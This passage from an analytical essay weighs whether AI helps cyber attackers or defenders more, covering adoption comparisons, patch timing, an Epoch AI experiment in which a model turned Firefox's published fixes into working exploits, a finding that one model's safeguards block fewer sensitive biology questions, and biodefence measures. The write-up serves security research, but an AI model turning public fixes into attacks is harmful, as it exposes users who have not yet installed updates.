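Maschmeyer blames defenders' slow adoption of AI on bureaucracy, particularly security work done to satisfy rules rather than to stop attacks. This is plausible, but he gives no adoption figures. Surveys of security teams would help only if the questions were precise. A team that uses a chatbot to summarise alerts and a team that lets agents repair code overnight would both answer yes if asked whether they use AI.

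Comparisons of adoption also tend to go wrong because news about attackers covers the first to do something, while news about defenders covers the typical organisation. Suppose 1,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders adopt a new tool at the same rate, with the first on each side starting in week one and half having started by month 12. Comparing the first attacker with the median defender would suggest that attackers are almost a year ahead, and comparing the first defender with the median attacker would suggest the opposite.

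A fair test of who adopts AI faster would compare the first users on both sides, or the typical users on both sides. Warnings about nimble criminals and slow companies usually compare the first criminal users with typical companies. The account of Glasswing's head start does the reverse, comparing some of the best-equipped defenders in the world with attackers who wait for a public model. AISI's comparisons of open and closed models are fair in a similar way, since both models attempt the same tasks under the same limits, although AISI thinks it may slightly underestimate the open ones because it did not tune its methods to them.

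For estimating harm, though, it can be right to compare early attackers with late defenders. A gang that attacks anyone with an unrepaired system will find the slowest defenders, so the gap between the two groups determines how many victims it has. When a state attacks a particular ministry, only the abilities of that state and that ministry matter. An average over all attackers and defenders describes neither case well.

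### From a published fix to a protected user

Publishing a fix can alert attackers to a flaw before users are protected. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned about AI's effect on the speed of attacks. Uren (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited.

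*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that addresses part of this question. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each of six recent Firefox versions came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced a working attack on every version within its 48-hour limit, for about $1,000 each. Firefox now sends out updates every week.

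Suppose fixes become public at random times during a weekly cycle and all go into the next update, and that an attacker needs two days to prepare an attack. The attacker will be ready before the update for five fixes out of seven. With updates every three and a half days, that falls to three out of seven, and with daily updates the attacker is always too late, at least for users who install them at once. A defender can therefore gain a lot without better AI by releasing fixes sooner or keeping them private until they are ready to send.

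The experiment is not a record of real attacks. The team spent more than $100,000 on preparation and trials before reaching the $1,000 price, and a similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. They also helped defenders by reporting a further flaw that the attacks on the latest versions needed, which Mozilla repaired in late October.

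The experiment also compares how fast an attacker could be with how often a company releases updates. Users add another delay when they put off installing those updates, and this delay can be by far the longest. The WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier. Cutting an attacker's preparation from two weeks to two days would hardly matter for machines that go without an update that long, since they remain exposed for much longer than either.

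Average times to exploitation and repair are easy to misread because, like Anthropic's two-week average for patches, they usually leave out flaws that nobody has exploited or repaired yet. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws out of 100, both within three days, and maintainers repair 90 of the 100 in 30 days on average. Attackers would seem ten times as fast, even if maintainers had repaired the two dangerous flaws on the first day and left minor ones for months. A like-for-like comparison would follow the same flaws from publication and record whether an attack or an installed repair came first for each.

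Counts of newly published flaws also can't show whether harmful and defensive uses are spreading at the same pace. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a surge of critical flaws that some people had begun to call "Black October". Lambert, who has argued in favour of open models, wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but also took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. One would expect such a surge when defenders are clearing out old flaws, but also shortly before a wave of attacks, because some users haven't yet repaired the published flaws. A large part of the problem is that, as the National Academies point out, there is no widely accepted way to track AI's cyber abilities as they change.

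### Why biology is different

These intervals don't necessarily apply to biology, and AISI warns that its results are not evidence about other abilities. Access may be just as easy in biology, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it compared. But this finding only covers how readily the model answers, not how good the answers are or what anyone could do with them.

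The larger difference between biology and cybersecurity is in adoption and effect, which in biology are physical and slow for both harmful and defensive uses. Computer code can go from a model to a target in seconds, and a failed attempt may cost a few dollars. Laboratory work requires equipment and materials, and a mistake can set it back by weeks. In the Active Site trial, many novices needed weeks to learn to grow cells. An attacker can copy a working exploit as often as he likes, but he has to repeat a successful biological procedure by hand, and it can fail each time.

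Defenders are also slow in biology. A software company can send a repair to every customer overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories, refrigerated transport and people to inject it. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised its first vaccine about 11 months later, in December, after an exceptional effort. Nobody has shown that defenders have the same lead of four to seven months in biology as in cybersecurity. Even if they did, that would not be long enough to develop a vaccine at that speed, and they would not know which disease to prepare for.

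Biological defences may not last, because immunity can fade, viruses change, and nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a weakness. A contagious disease also spreads without further effort from the attacker, so a single successful attack could do enormous harm before most defences were in place. The slow pace of laboratory work therefore protects people mainly by making a first successful attack less likely.

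Defenders in biology can intervene at points that have no close equivalent in software. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for and refuse dangerous requests, so an attacker with an excellent model may still be unable to get the material. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, stockpiling protective masks and improving ventilation help against threats that nobody has identified yet. These measures take years to put in place, but governments can start before any particular model comes out, and the measures don't depend on defenders getting that model first.
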